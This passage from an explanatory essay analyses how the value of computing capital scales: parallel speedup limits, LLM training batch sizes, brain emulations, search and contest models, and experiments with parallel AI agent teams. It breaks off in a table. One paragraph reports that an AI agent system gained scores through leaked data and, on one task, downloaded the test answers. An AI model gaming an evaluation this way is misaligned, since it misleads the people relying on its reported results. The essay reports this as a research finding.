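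Many programs also need each processor to communicate with only a few others. In a weather model, each processor can take a block of the atmosphere and exchange data across the block's outer faces with its neighbours. A block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells has 6 outer cell faces for every 100 cells inside. If the firm spreads the same grid over a thousand times as many processors, each block shrinks to 10 × 10 × 10 cells and has 60 outer faces per 100 cells. If the grid instead grows in proportion to the number of processors, the blocks stay the same size, and each processor exchanges the same amount of data as before. This is another reason a growing job scales better than a fixed one.

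### Splitting one AI training run

Training a large language model involves all of these limits. The processors run the model on a batch of text and calculate how to adjust its parameters to reduce its errors. They apply the adjustment before starting the next batch, so they have to process the batches in sequence. They also have to compute the layers of the network in sequence within each batch.

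*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to split the work of training a model among processors. They can take different parts of the batch, different slices of each layer, different layers, or different "experts", which are sections of a layer that each handle some of the text. When machines hold different layers, the later ones must wait for the earlier ones. With eight groups of machines in a row and a batch cut into eight pieces, a simple schedule leaves each group idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 56 pieces reduces this to 11%. Better schedules can remove the idle time, but they also need many pieces, so a company that wants to use more machines will generally want larger batches.

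Larger batches help less and less. A batch is a sample of text, so the adjustment calculated from it is a noisy estimate of the best one, and a larger sample reduces the noise. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues proposed that a step with batch size b reduces the model's error by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. When b equals b_noise, the critical batch size, a step achieves half of that maximum. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times as much computation per step yields 1.8 times the progress. The number of steps needed is proportional to 1 + b_noise/b, which has the same form as the running time in Amdahl's law. The steps that would remain with an infinite batch act as the serial part.

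*Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) measures this limit by training a model at six batch sizes from 64 to 2,048. The critical batch size was about 570 for error on held-out data. On every other measure, going from 1,024 to 2,048 saved no training steps.

The critical size grows with the length of the run, but not as fast. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted law in which the critical size is proportional to the number of training tokens (pieces of words) raised to the power 0.47. For 100 billion tokens, the law gives a batch of 3.4 million tokens and a run of about 30,000 steps. Extended to a trillion tokens, it gives a batch of 10 million tokens and about 100,000 steps. With ten times as much text, the company can therefore divide each batch among about three times as many processors, but it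 must also take more than three times as many steps in sequence.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, find that the theory doesn't fit a now common training schedule, which holds the size of the adjustments constant for most of the run. In their revised theory, one batch size minimises the total text needed to reach the target, and some smaller sizes can't reach it at all. Up to the best size, a larger batch reduces both the text and the number of steps needed.

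When a company runs short of text and has to train on the same material repeatedly, a small batch on fewer processors can produce a better model than a large batch on more processors, even with a fixed deadline. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches than usual work best in this case, probably because their noise keeps the model from fitting the repeated text too closely.

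Moving data also limits how far a computation can be split. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an Nvidia H100 can perform about 299 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To keep the chip busy, each matrix it multiplies should be at least about 900 numbers on a side. Splitting a run among more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller, so beyond some point the chips must wait for data.

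For a three-month run, they estimate that this waiting becomes serious above 10^28 arithmetic operations, about a hundred times the largest run at the time. With the fastest existing connections between chips, the limit would be nearer 10^30. Beyond about 10^31, signal delays would make the run impossible at any efficiency. A three-month run has 78 seconds for each step if it takes 100,000 steps but less than a second if it takes ten million, and every batch still has to pass through all the layers in order.

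These limits depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that it should grow as the 1/6 power of the computation in a run. The fitted law above implies a power of 0.235 if the amount of text grows as the square root of computation, a common rule for training efficiently. For a run 10,000 times larger, the critical batch would be 4.6 times larger under the first rule and 8.7 times larger under the second. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limits. Better connections between chips might allow runs up to a hundred times larger, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect that going further would require new training algorithms.

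### Speedups greater than the number of processors

Programmers sometimes report a superlinear speedup, meaning that p processors ran a job more than p times faster than one. This happens either because the extra processors added some other resource or because the single processor was running an inefficient program. Otherwise the speedup could not exceed p, because one processor could do the work of all p by taking their steps in turn, and would need at most p times as long.

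When adding processors speeds up a job more than proportionally, the reason is usually that each processor brings its own fast memory. Suppose a job repeatedly uses 100 megabytes of data, and each processor has a 32-megabyte cache, a small memory from which it can read three times faster than from main memory. On one processor, most of the data don't fit in the cache, and in the worst case every read is slow. With four processors, each needs only 25 megabytes, so every read is fast and the job runs up to 12 times faster. At that upper limit, speed grows as the number of processors raised to the power of about 1.8. Going from four processors to eight at most doubles the speed, because the data already fit, so eight processors run the job at most 24 times faster than one. Extrapolating from the first four would give about 42 times.

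Luck can have a similar effect in a search. For example, one person might look through 100 drawers in order, while two people split the same search by starting at drawers 1 and 51. The pair finds the missing item 51 times faster if it is in drawer 51, but gains nothing if it is in drawer 50. Averaged over all possible locations of the item, one person opens 50.5 drawers and each of the pair opens 25.5, so the speedup is 1.98.

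Even the average speedup can be superlinear when search times vary widely. Suppose a program makes random choices and finishes in either 1 minute or 1,000 minutes, with equal odds. One processor needs about 500 minutes on average. Ten processors that each run their own copy and stop when the first one finishes need about 2 minutes, a speedup of roughly 250. But a single processor that restarts the program after each unsuccessful minute also needs only 2 minutes on average. If the ten processors also restart this way, they need about 1 minute, and the speedup is about 2.

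The batch sizes of Zhou and colleagues could produce the same illusion. If a company starts with a batch that is too small and adds chips to enlarge it, the run needs fewer steps and less text, so it can speed up by a larger factor than the increase in chips. But a single chip could have processed the larger batch piece by piece and saved the same amount of text. An agent that measures an ε above 1 in a program's speed should first try to improve the program on its existing machines.

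### The price of speed

An agent can also buy faster processors instead of more processors. When the firm runs its original forecast on 100 processors, the serial part takes 5 of the 5.95 minutes. Another 100 processors would raise the speedup only from 16.8 to 18.3. Replacing the processor that does the serial part with one twice as fast would raise the speedup to 29. The firm should prefer the fast processor even if it costs as much as 100 ordinary ones.

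Such processors may not be for sale at any reasonable price. Making a given chip run faster usually requires a higher voltage, and its power use then rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that hardware designers should put more effort into fast sequential machines that move less data.

Running a program faster costs much less if the program divides well among processors. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the hardware cost of running an emulation of a human brain, or "em", would be roughly proportional to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Above that, each 1% increase in speed would raise the cost by more than 1%, and the cost would rise without limit as the speed approached a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Very slow ems would also be expensive for the amount of thinking they do, since the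 hardware has to store a whole mind however slowly it runs. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) says the cost would be roughly proportional to speed from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster.

The owner of an em (an emulated brain) can increase its speed in proportion to the number of processors, up to a limit, because a brain consists of a great many slow parts working at once. Suppose each brain cell needs an update every thousandth of a second, and a processor can do an update in a billionth of a second. One processor can then serve a million cells at human speed. To double the em's speed, its owner buys twice as many processors and gives each one half as many cells. At a million times human speed, each processor has only one cell, and going faster requires faster processors or a way to split the work on a single cell.

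In that range, one em at double speed costs as much as two at normal speed. The fast em can do both slower ems' jobs in turn, and can finish a long chain of reasoning in half the time. Hanson notes that it would lose some time switching between jobs, and that its skills might suit each job less well than a specialist's. Fast ems are therefore most attractive for jobs whose parts depend closely on one another, and Hanson suggests that a single very fast em might write an entire large software system.

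A workforce of ems could avoid some of the losses from parallel work by running faster instead of growing, although that would not speed up research steps that wait on physical experiments. An em still couldn't run ordinary serial software any faster than its processors allow. For this reason, Hanson expects ems to use much less of it.

Faster minds are also more sensitive to communication delays. According to *The Age of Em*, ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable lag. At a million times human speed, the same calculation gives 15 metres, so the fastest minds in a civilisation spread across a star system would wait a very long time for each other's messages.

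## From finished computations to value

Even a program that splits perfectly among machines can have steeply diminishing returns. Suppose a job takes one machine 100 days. Ten machines finish it in 10 days, saving 90 days. A hundred machines finish it in one day, so the additional 90 machines save only 9 more days. With N machines, the saving is 100 × (1 − 1/N) days. If every day saved is worth the same amount, ε is 1/(N − 1), which is 0.11 at 10 machines and 0.01 at 100.

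Each day saved is often worth the same amount. The economist F. M. Scherer (2011) points out in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that a finished research project yields benefits over time, so a delay forfeits the benefits that would have come in meanwhile. If the result of the 100-day job earns $1,000 a day, the first ten machines bring in an extra $90,000 by saving 90 days, and the next 90 machines add $9,000 by saving nine more.

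The returns are much better for an agent with a queue of jobs. If each job takes one machine 100 days, a hundred machines finish 100 jobs in 100 days, while one machine would need 27 years. This works even if each job is purely serial, because every machine can take a different job. Splitting the jobs across machines only makes the results arrive earlier on average. If all the machines work on one job at a time, the average job is ready after about 50 days instead of 100.

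### Results that add up

When an agent wants many separate results, their total value is the sum

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N

If each result is worth the same, V is N times v and returns are linear. Usually some jobs are worth more than others, and a sensible agent does the most valuable ones first. Suppose the forecasting firm's kth-best customer pays 1/√k as much as its best one, so the hundredth-best pays a tenth as much. The total then grows roughly as √N, so ε is about 0.5, even though serving a hundred customers takes a hundred times as much computation as serving one.

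If each job is instead worth 10% less than the one before, the total cannot exceed ten times the value of the first job. An agent with 50 machines already gets 99.5% of that limit.

### One success among many tries

Sometimes the agent needs only one success, such as a material that works or a proof that a computer can check. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

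1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.01, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.0004 |

Returns to additional tries are close to linear while overall success remains unlikely, then fall sharply. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, derives how many tries to pay for. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the Nth try matters only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds an expected (1 − p)^(N−1) × p times the value of success. The agent should add tries until this expected gain falls below the cost of another try.

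If each try has a 1% chance of success and costs $1,000, a success worth $1 million justifies 230 tries, and one worth $10 million justifies 459. Each further tenfold increase in the value of success adds 229 tries. The best number of tries thus grows only with the logarithm of that value, and an agent that overestimates it by a factor of two will buy only 69 tries too many.

The assumption that tries are independent is more dangerous. Suppose half of the firm's problems have a success rate of 2% per try and the other half are impossible for its program. The average success rate is still 1%, and ten tries solve 9.1% of the problems, nearly the same as in the table. But a hundred tries solve 43% instead of 63%, and no number of tries solves more than half. In a 1966 paper, Scherer warned of a similar problem in research organisations, where all the teams tend to follow the approach their leaders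 favour.

### The best of many tries

In other cases every try produces something usable, and the agent keeps the best. Suppose a program generates designs whose values follow a normal distribution with an average of $1 million and a standard deviation of $100,000. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap between the best and worst of N draws. The best draw is expected to lie half this gap above the average, which is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The best of 10 designs is therefore worth about $1.15 million and the best of 100 about $1.25 million. Over that range, ε is about 0.035.

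When N is large, the best of N draws lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. This formula is too high at practical sizes (3.03 instead of 2.51 for 100 draws), but it shows how slowly the best draw improves as N grows. If each design costs $1,000 to generate, the agent should generate about 40. At $500 each, it should generate about 75, so its total spending falls slightly, from about $40,000 to about $37,500.

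Returns are much higher when a few results are worth far more than the rest. In a distribution with a heavy tail, the chance that a value exceeds x falls only as a power of x, as 1/x^α. The best of N tries then grows as

N^(1/α)

so ε is 1/α. If α is 2, a hundred times as many tries produce a best result ten times as valuable. If α is below 1, the typical best result grows superlinearly. However, such a distribution has an infinite average, so real payoffs can follow it only up to some limit.

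Inventions have very uneven payoffs. Scherer (2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned 48% to 93% of all profits, depending on the sample. If those profits followed a power law, α would lie between about 1.03 and 1.5, and ε between about 0.7 and 0.97.

But Scherer finds that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve, usually fits better. Scherer's simulations use a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation multiplies the payoff by ten. With that distribution, the typical best result has an ε of about 0.97 between 10 and 100 tries, 0.73 between 100 and 1,000, and about 0.54 between 1,000 and a million. An agent that measured ε on a few dozen tries could easily conclude that its returns were linear.

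These figures also assume that the agent can tell which result is best. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) considers the case where the agent judges each result with some error. If errors and quality follow bell curves of equal width, the gain from choosing shrinks by 29%, and the agent needs about 42 tries to do as well as 10 with perfect judgement. If large errors are more common than large differences in quality, the top score becomes more likely to be due to error as the number of tries grows, and more tries may add almost nothing.

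### When a duplicate is worth nothing

A firm learns nothing new from a second copy of the same forecast. (Whether a second copy of a happy mind adds value is a separate ethical question.) Scherer illustrates duplication with a dartboard of 100 cells, each holding a different payoff. Each research project is a dart that lands on a random cell, and only the first dart to hit a cell earns its payoff. The probability that all N darts miss a given cell is 0.99^N, so the expected number of different cells hit is 100 × (1 − 0.99^N). A hundred darts hit about 63 different cells, and the other 37 or so land on cells already hit, which agrees with the roughly 36 duplicates in the simulations.

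An agent that wastes many darts should sometimes throw more of them than one that wastes none. When a dart costs $4,000, an agent with perfect aim throws 29, one at each cell worth more than that. An agent with random aim does best with at least 100, because it can't reach the valuable cells without hitting many others. At $8,000 a dart, the numbers are nearly equal, at 19 for perfect aim and about 20 for random aim.

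An agent that owns all the machines can keep a list of what they have tried and give each machine a different cell, so that 100 darts hit all 100 cells. This removes exact repeats but can't remove the overlap between tries that look different and depend on the same idea.

### Thresholds

Value can rise faster than computing capital when partial progress is worth little. If the result of the 100-day job has value only if it arrives within five days, 19 machines produce no value, 20 produce the full value, and a thousand produce no more than 20.

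Uncertainty smooths out such jumps. Suppose a product needs two separate successes, each try has a 1% chance of success, and one success alone is worth nothing. Ten tries have a 0.43% chance of producing both successes, and twenty tries have a 1.7% chance. Doubling the tries nearly quadruples the expected value, so ε is close to 2. From 100 tries to 200, the chance rises from 26% to 60%, which is slightly superlinear. From 200 to 400, it rises only to 91%, which is sublinear.

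Long tasks can produce a similar effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider an AI model that completes each step correctly with probability p and fails the whole task if it makes one mistake. The length of task that it completes half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If any error ruins a task and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long, which may be worth ten times as much.

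The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers and found that accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made the models more likely to err again. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

The formula also doesn't specify how much computation is needed to improve accuracy. The task length H is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate, so returns to computation are linear only if doubling it halves the error rate. If doubling computation cut errors by 10%, H would rise by only 11%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.15. Computation can therefore have sharply diminishing returns even when improvements in accuracy have increasing returns.

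### Contests

In a contest, the value of an agent's machines depends on how many its rival has. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two formulas for the chance of winning. If the two sides commit resources C₁ and C₂, the first side's chance can depend on their ratio,

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

or on their difference,

1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where m and k measure how strongly resources decide the outcome. For a rival with 100 units, they give:

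| Own units | Ratio, m = 1 | Ratio, m = 3 | Difference, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| 50 | 33% | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| 400 | 80% | 98% | almost 100% |

With m = 3, going from 50 units to 100 makes winning 4.5 times as likely, but going from 100 to 200 makes it only 1.8 times as likely. With m at or below 1, marginal returns diminish from the start. Hirshleifer prefers the difference formula for many real conflicts, partly because under it the chance of winning rises fastest exactly when the two sides are equal, which fits military experience.

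The ratio formula with m = 1 also describes a race to find the best design. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, presents a proof of this by the economists Baye and Hoppe for firms that each run some number of independent trials and enter their best result. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best result overall, so a firm that runs two thirds of the trials wins two thirds of the time. Extra trials may therefore improve the quality of an agent's best result very little but still greatly increase its chance of winning.

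In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found something close to this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AI models with different amounts of computation and had them play one another. A model with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones notes that the same win rate would result if each player drew a number of random strategies proportional to its computation and the player with the best strategy won, but considers the agreement a coincidence on the evidence so far.

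Ten times as much computation raised a model's Elo rating by about 500 points. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means odds of ten to one, so the odds of winning grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 1.25, which is Hirshleifer's m. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) estimates m at about 1.3 for Jones's data and finds much smaller values for the games Connect Four and Pentago.

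With the ratio formula, ε equals m times the player's chance of losing. At m = 1.3, ε is 0.65 between equal players, and returns are superlinear only for a player with less than about 40% of its opponent's computation.

These figures hold the rival's resources fixed. If both sides double their resources, the odds stay the same and neither side gains from the extra machines. When two equal rivals compete for a prize worth W under the ratio formula, with m no greater than 2, each spends mW/4. This follows the spending rule for a single buyer, in which the best spending is ε (here m/2) times expected winnings (here W/2). Society may get nothing for the money unless the contest also produces something useful, such as a better design.

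### Small advantages and large payoffs

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that such contests undermine a common case against powerful AI. The essay responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who reasons that the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the mind's intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as capable as its human designers could design a mind only 1.41 times as capable as those humans, or about 70% as capable as the AI itself.

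Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, and that Naam treats the AI's computing resources as fixed when it could acquire more. Even if extra computation improved performance only slightly, a slight improvement can be worth a great deal. For example, a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few percent gains a lot by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes.

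Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches.

The argument is convincing that a small gain in performance need not mean a small gain in value, but it is weaker as a case for high returns to computing. The chess program led by 476 Elo points, and at the rate Jones measured for Hex, a lead of that size takes about nine times the opponent's computation. Once a player wins 99.8% of matches, further improvement is worth almost nothing in that contest. Rivals can also respond by buying more machines.

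A small advantage accumulates only if it persists over many rounds. An investor who earns 1% more than others each year ends up 35% ahead after 30 years, if competitors don't copy the method. In a single war or election, a small advantage has no chance to accumulate, and luck may decide the outcome. Small advantages are worth most to an agent that is close behind a rival, faces the same contest many times, and can reinvest what it wins.

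### Trying approaches together or in turn

An agent that needs one success can make its attempts in parallel or wait for each result before starting the next. Economists studied this choice in military research during the 1950s and 1960s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends parallel approaches when the advance sought is large, when the best approach is very uncertain, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

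In an example that Nelson published in 1961, an air force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it takes another 50 months and $100 million. Scherer adds the option of building prototypes in turn and stopping at the first good one, which gives these expected results:

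| Strategy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58.0 months |
| Two together | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three together | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four together | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to two in turn | $84 million | 62.8 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes in parallel is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second improves the chance of avoiding an expensive design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three in parallel is best. If a month costs less than about $500,000, building up to three, one at a time, is the best of these strategies.

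Scherer concludes more generally from this trade-off that the more a finished project will earn per year, the more approaches the agent should run at once. Learning from failures favours trying approaches one at a time, since only later attempts can benefit. Parallel work becomes more attractive when teams can help each other as they work, or when the agent wants the best of several successes. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* also notes that running several approaches gives a manager better information and keeps options open.

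Schedules that run some tries in parallel and others in sequence often do well. In one of Scherer's calculations, each try has a 1% chance of success and costs $1,000, and a success earns $25,000 a year. If all the tries must happen in the first year, the most profitable plan has 108 tries and a 66% chance of success. If they can be spread over two years, the best plan has up to 174 tries and an 83% chance of success. It needs only about 123 tries on average, because the second half is unnecessary if the first succeeds. The two-year plan is substantially more profitable than the one-year plan, but extending it to three or four years adds little.

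An agent that owns its computers saves money by cancelling tries only if it has other work for them. Running tries one at a time therefore makes most sense when the agent rents its machines or has other valuable jobs waiting. If the machines would otherwise sit idle, the agent should run as many different tries at once as it can.

### Whether more reasoning can beat a logarithm

Many methods of thinking harder seem to give logarithmic returns, so each doubling of computation brings the same improvement. If V is proportional to ln K, with K measured in units where V is zero at K = 1, then ε is 1/ln K, or about 0.14 at K = 1,000 and 0.07 at K = 1,000,000.

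For independent tries, this limit follows from a short proof. Let X be the quality of one try and t any positive number. Then

e^(t × expected best) ≤ expected value of e^(t × best) ≤ N × expected value of e^(tX)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of N positive numbers is no greater than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

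expected best ≤ (ln N + ln(expected value of e^(tX))) / t

For a fixed t, the right-hand side grows only as ln N. The proof requires the expected value of e^(tX) to be finite for some positive t, which is not true of power-law or log-normal payoffs. With those payoffs, value can grow faster than ln N, provided the agent can recognise an exceptional result.

Searching through plans often has the same limit. If each step offers ten choices, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computation. Prediction can be just as hard to extend. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, the firm must halve its initial errors to see two days further, however powerful its computers are.

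Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) finds this pattern in OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Their scores rose in nearly straight lines on charts where each step along the horizontal axis multiplied the computation per answer. Repeated independent attempts produced similar lines, so the charts alone could not show that the models used computation better than brute force. Forethought argues that a better method should produce a steeper line or a higher ceiling. For example, alpha-beta pruning, which lets game programs skip hopeless moves, can double how far ahead they look for the same computation, doubling the slope of the line while the returns remain logarithmic.

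Whether returns look logarithmic also depends on the scale used to measure performance. In Jones's experiments, a model's Elo rating grew with the logarithm of computation, while its odds of winning the same games grew faster than computation. Logarithmic growth in test scores is therefore weak evidence about value until someone works out what an extra point is worth.

Working in sequence can sometimes avoid the limit entirely. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries, and each extra dial adds at most ten tries instead of multiplying the number by ten. Reasoning can work this way when the agent can check partial results and build on them, as mathematicians do with lemmas. If each round of work adds the same improvement, returns are linear for as long as the improvements last. If the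 nth round adds only 1/n as much as the first, the total again grows logarithmically.

An agent can also change the problem. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that navigate poorly until someone paints lines or puts barcodes on the floor. More data may help when more computation alone does not, though data then becomes a complementary input. Training is another option, since Jones found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play.

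The case for logarithmic returns is strong for independent tries with ordinary variation in quality and for searches without useful feedback, but it does not extend to reasoning in general. When an agent's machines work in parallel, returns depend mainly on whether the machines can share checkable partial results, since otherwise they are only making independent tries.

### Deciding which case applies

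To choose a formula, an agent can work through the following steps for each use of its machines:

1. Ask what a second finished result would be worth. If it would be worth about as much as the first, list the available jobs from most to least valuable and add up their values.
2. If only one result is wanted, and its quality is fixed, multiply the time saved by the value of a day. Check for deadlines, which turn a smooth curve into a step.
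3. If tries can fail, estimate the success rate from a small batch and then test a batch ten times larger. A shortfall against 1 − (1 − p)^N suggests that the tries fail together.
4. If only the best result counts, compare the value that one try in 100 exceeds with the value that one in 10 exceeds. With a power-law tail, their ratio is 10^(1/α), so a ratio of 3.2 implies an ε of 0.5. Repeat the comparison further out, because a log-normal tail gives a falling ε.
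5. If there is a rival or a threshold, estimate how far away it is and whether the rival will respond.
6. If tries could build on one another, compare one long run with many short ones at the same total cost.

Most agents have several uses for their machines. If an agent divides its machines so that one more would be worth the same in every use, its overall ε is the average across uses, weighted by how much value each provides. For example, if the forecasting firm gets 80% of its value from serving separate customers, with an ε of 0.9, and 20% from producing forecasts earlier, with an ε of 0.1, its overall ε is 0.74.

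## Measuring returns to parallel AI agents

The firm's overall exponent of 0.74 came from assumed exponents for each use. A buyer that can run the same job on different amounts of hardware can measure ε instead, and researchers have done this most thoroughly with AI agents. These agents are language models that work through tasks on their own, running programs and reading the results. More computing capital lets a buyer run more agents at once.

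### Designing the test

The buyer picks a task and a time limit, runs the task with different numbers of agents, and records what each run cost and what its result was worth. Between any two sizes, the local exponent is

ε = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(K₂/K₁)

where V is the average value and K is the number of machines, or total spending if prices are constant. If four times as many agents produce 50% more value, ε is 0.29. The time limit has to stay fixed, because otherwise the test mixes the returns to more agents with the returns to waiting longer.

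The sizes should be far apart. A 5% error in one of the values shifts ε by 0.07 if one size is double the other, but by only 0.02 if it is ten times the other. But widely spaced sizes give only an average exponent for the range between them, so the buyer also needs measurements at a few sizes near the stock it plans to own.

When agents work separately and only the best result counts, one large batch of runs is enough to estimate how the expected best score rises with the number of agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, run about 100 agents on each task and average the best score over every possible subset of a given size. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. The estimate is least reliable at the full batch size, because only one subset contains every run.

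### Converting scores into value

Most experiments report a score, and the exponent of a score can differ a lot from the exponent of value. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a system of AI agents on 30 machine learning contests from the website Kaggle. Their main score is the percentile rank, which is the system's position among the human entrants on a scale from 0 to 100. They also count medals. After 24 hours, the same runs give four different exponents:

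| What the buyer cares about | With 1 GPU | With 8 GPUs | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | 56.8 | 71.8 | 0.11 |
| Bronze medal or better | 41.1% | 57.8% | 0.16 |
| Silver medal or better | 32.2% | 50.0% | 0.21 |
| Gold medal | 20.0% | 32.2% | 0.23 |

A buyer that profits only from gold medals has twice the ε of one whose profit is proportional to percentile rank, so it should spend twice as large a share of the value it gets.

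Scores can also rise without any gain in value. On another set of 20 research tasks, the system beat the best published result on 11. The researchers read its code and found that 5 of those 11 relied on leaked data or other unfair advantages. On one task, the system had downloaded the test answers and scored 100%.

### From one agent to eight

In the Kaggle experiment, each subagent has its own GPU. A central program keeps a shared collection of solutions, and whenever a subagent is free, it receives one or two of the better ones to improve or combine. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran each contest three times for 72 hours. They also tried eight GPUs without the shared collection, so that each attempt started from scratch, and eight GPUs whose subagents graded their own work. These are the average percentile ranks:

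| Configuration | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, self-graded | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the first four GPUs. At 24 hours, the exponent of the score is 0.16 between one GPU and four, and 0.01 between four and eight. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the second exponent could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.2.

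To smooth out this noise, the researchers fit one formula to all their runs with 1, 2, 4 and 8 subagents:

score = 100 × g / (1 + g)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here N is the number of subagents, t is time in hours, and logarithms are base 10. The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in average scores. At 24 hours, it implies that ε falls from 0.20 with one subagent to 0.07 with eight.

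The formula assumes that the score keeps rising towards 100 as N grows, so it cannot show whether subagents start to interfere with each other above some number. A buyer who used it to plan a budget of 192 GPU-hours would run about 10 subagents for 19 hours, which is already more subagents than anyone tested. The number of subagents the formula gives grows with the square root of the budget.

The part of the formula that depends on N seems to carry over to other models. For a newer model, the researchers kept the constant 4.854, estimated the other two constants from runs with one and two subagents, and predicted the scores with eight. The typical error was 3.6 points. A buyer that upgrades its model but organises its agents the same way may therefore need only a small new test.

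### Separate agents, one team or several teams

A buyer with 100 agents can run them separately and keep the best result, put them all in one team, or form several teams and keep the best team's result. Wang and colleagues compare these options on 12 tasks, which include speeding up programs for GPUs and translating a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The agents have 12 hours, and a scorer grades every attempt. Teammates share a forum where they post what they tried and how it scored.

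Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. On all four, a single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64, much as speedup falls under Gunther's law once a machine is too large. However, the researchers ran each team size above ten only one to five times. The forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts in the teams of 64 and 100, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

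Teams do well because working together raises the average result by more than the buyer loses from having fewer tries. On one task, classifying the points of a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores are normally distributed, the earlier figures for the best of many tries imply a score of about 82 for the best of 100 agents and about 92 for the best of ten teams. The predicted advantage for teams was therefore 13%, and the measured advantage was 17%. Across all 12 tasks, this calculation correctly predicted the winning side on nine, but its estimate of the gap was often far off.

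How the agents are organised also affects ε. From 10 agents to 20, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score of teams of ten and 0.64% to the score of separate agents, so ε was roughly 0.17 for the teams and 0.09 for the separate agents. The difference is larger on the proof task, where one agent scored 3.5 out of 100 on average, a team of ten scored 23.2, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. That gives an ε of 0.82 from one agent to ten and 0.37 from ten to a hundred. The best of 100 separate agents scored only 19.0. Measuring one fixed arrangement may understate the returns to hardware, so a buyer estimating them should use the best arrangement it can find at each size.

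When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, the teams did worse on all three reported tasks than agents working separately, partly because workers had to wait for the manager.

The highest exponents come from very hard tasks. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested teams on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it solves less than 1% of the games alone, although newer models solve them easily.

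| | 3 agents | 5 agents | ε |
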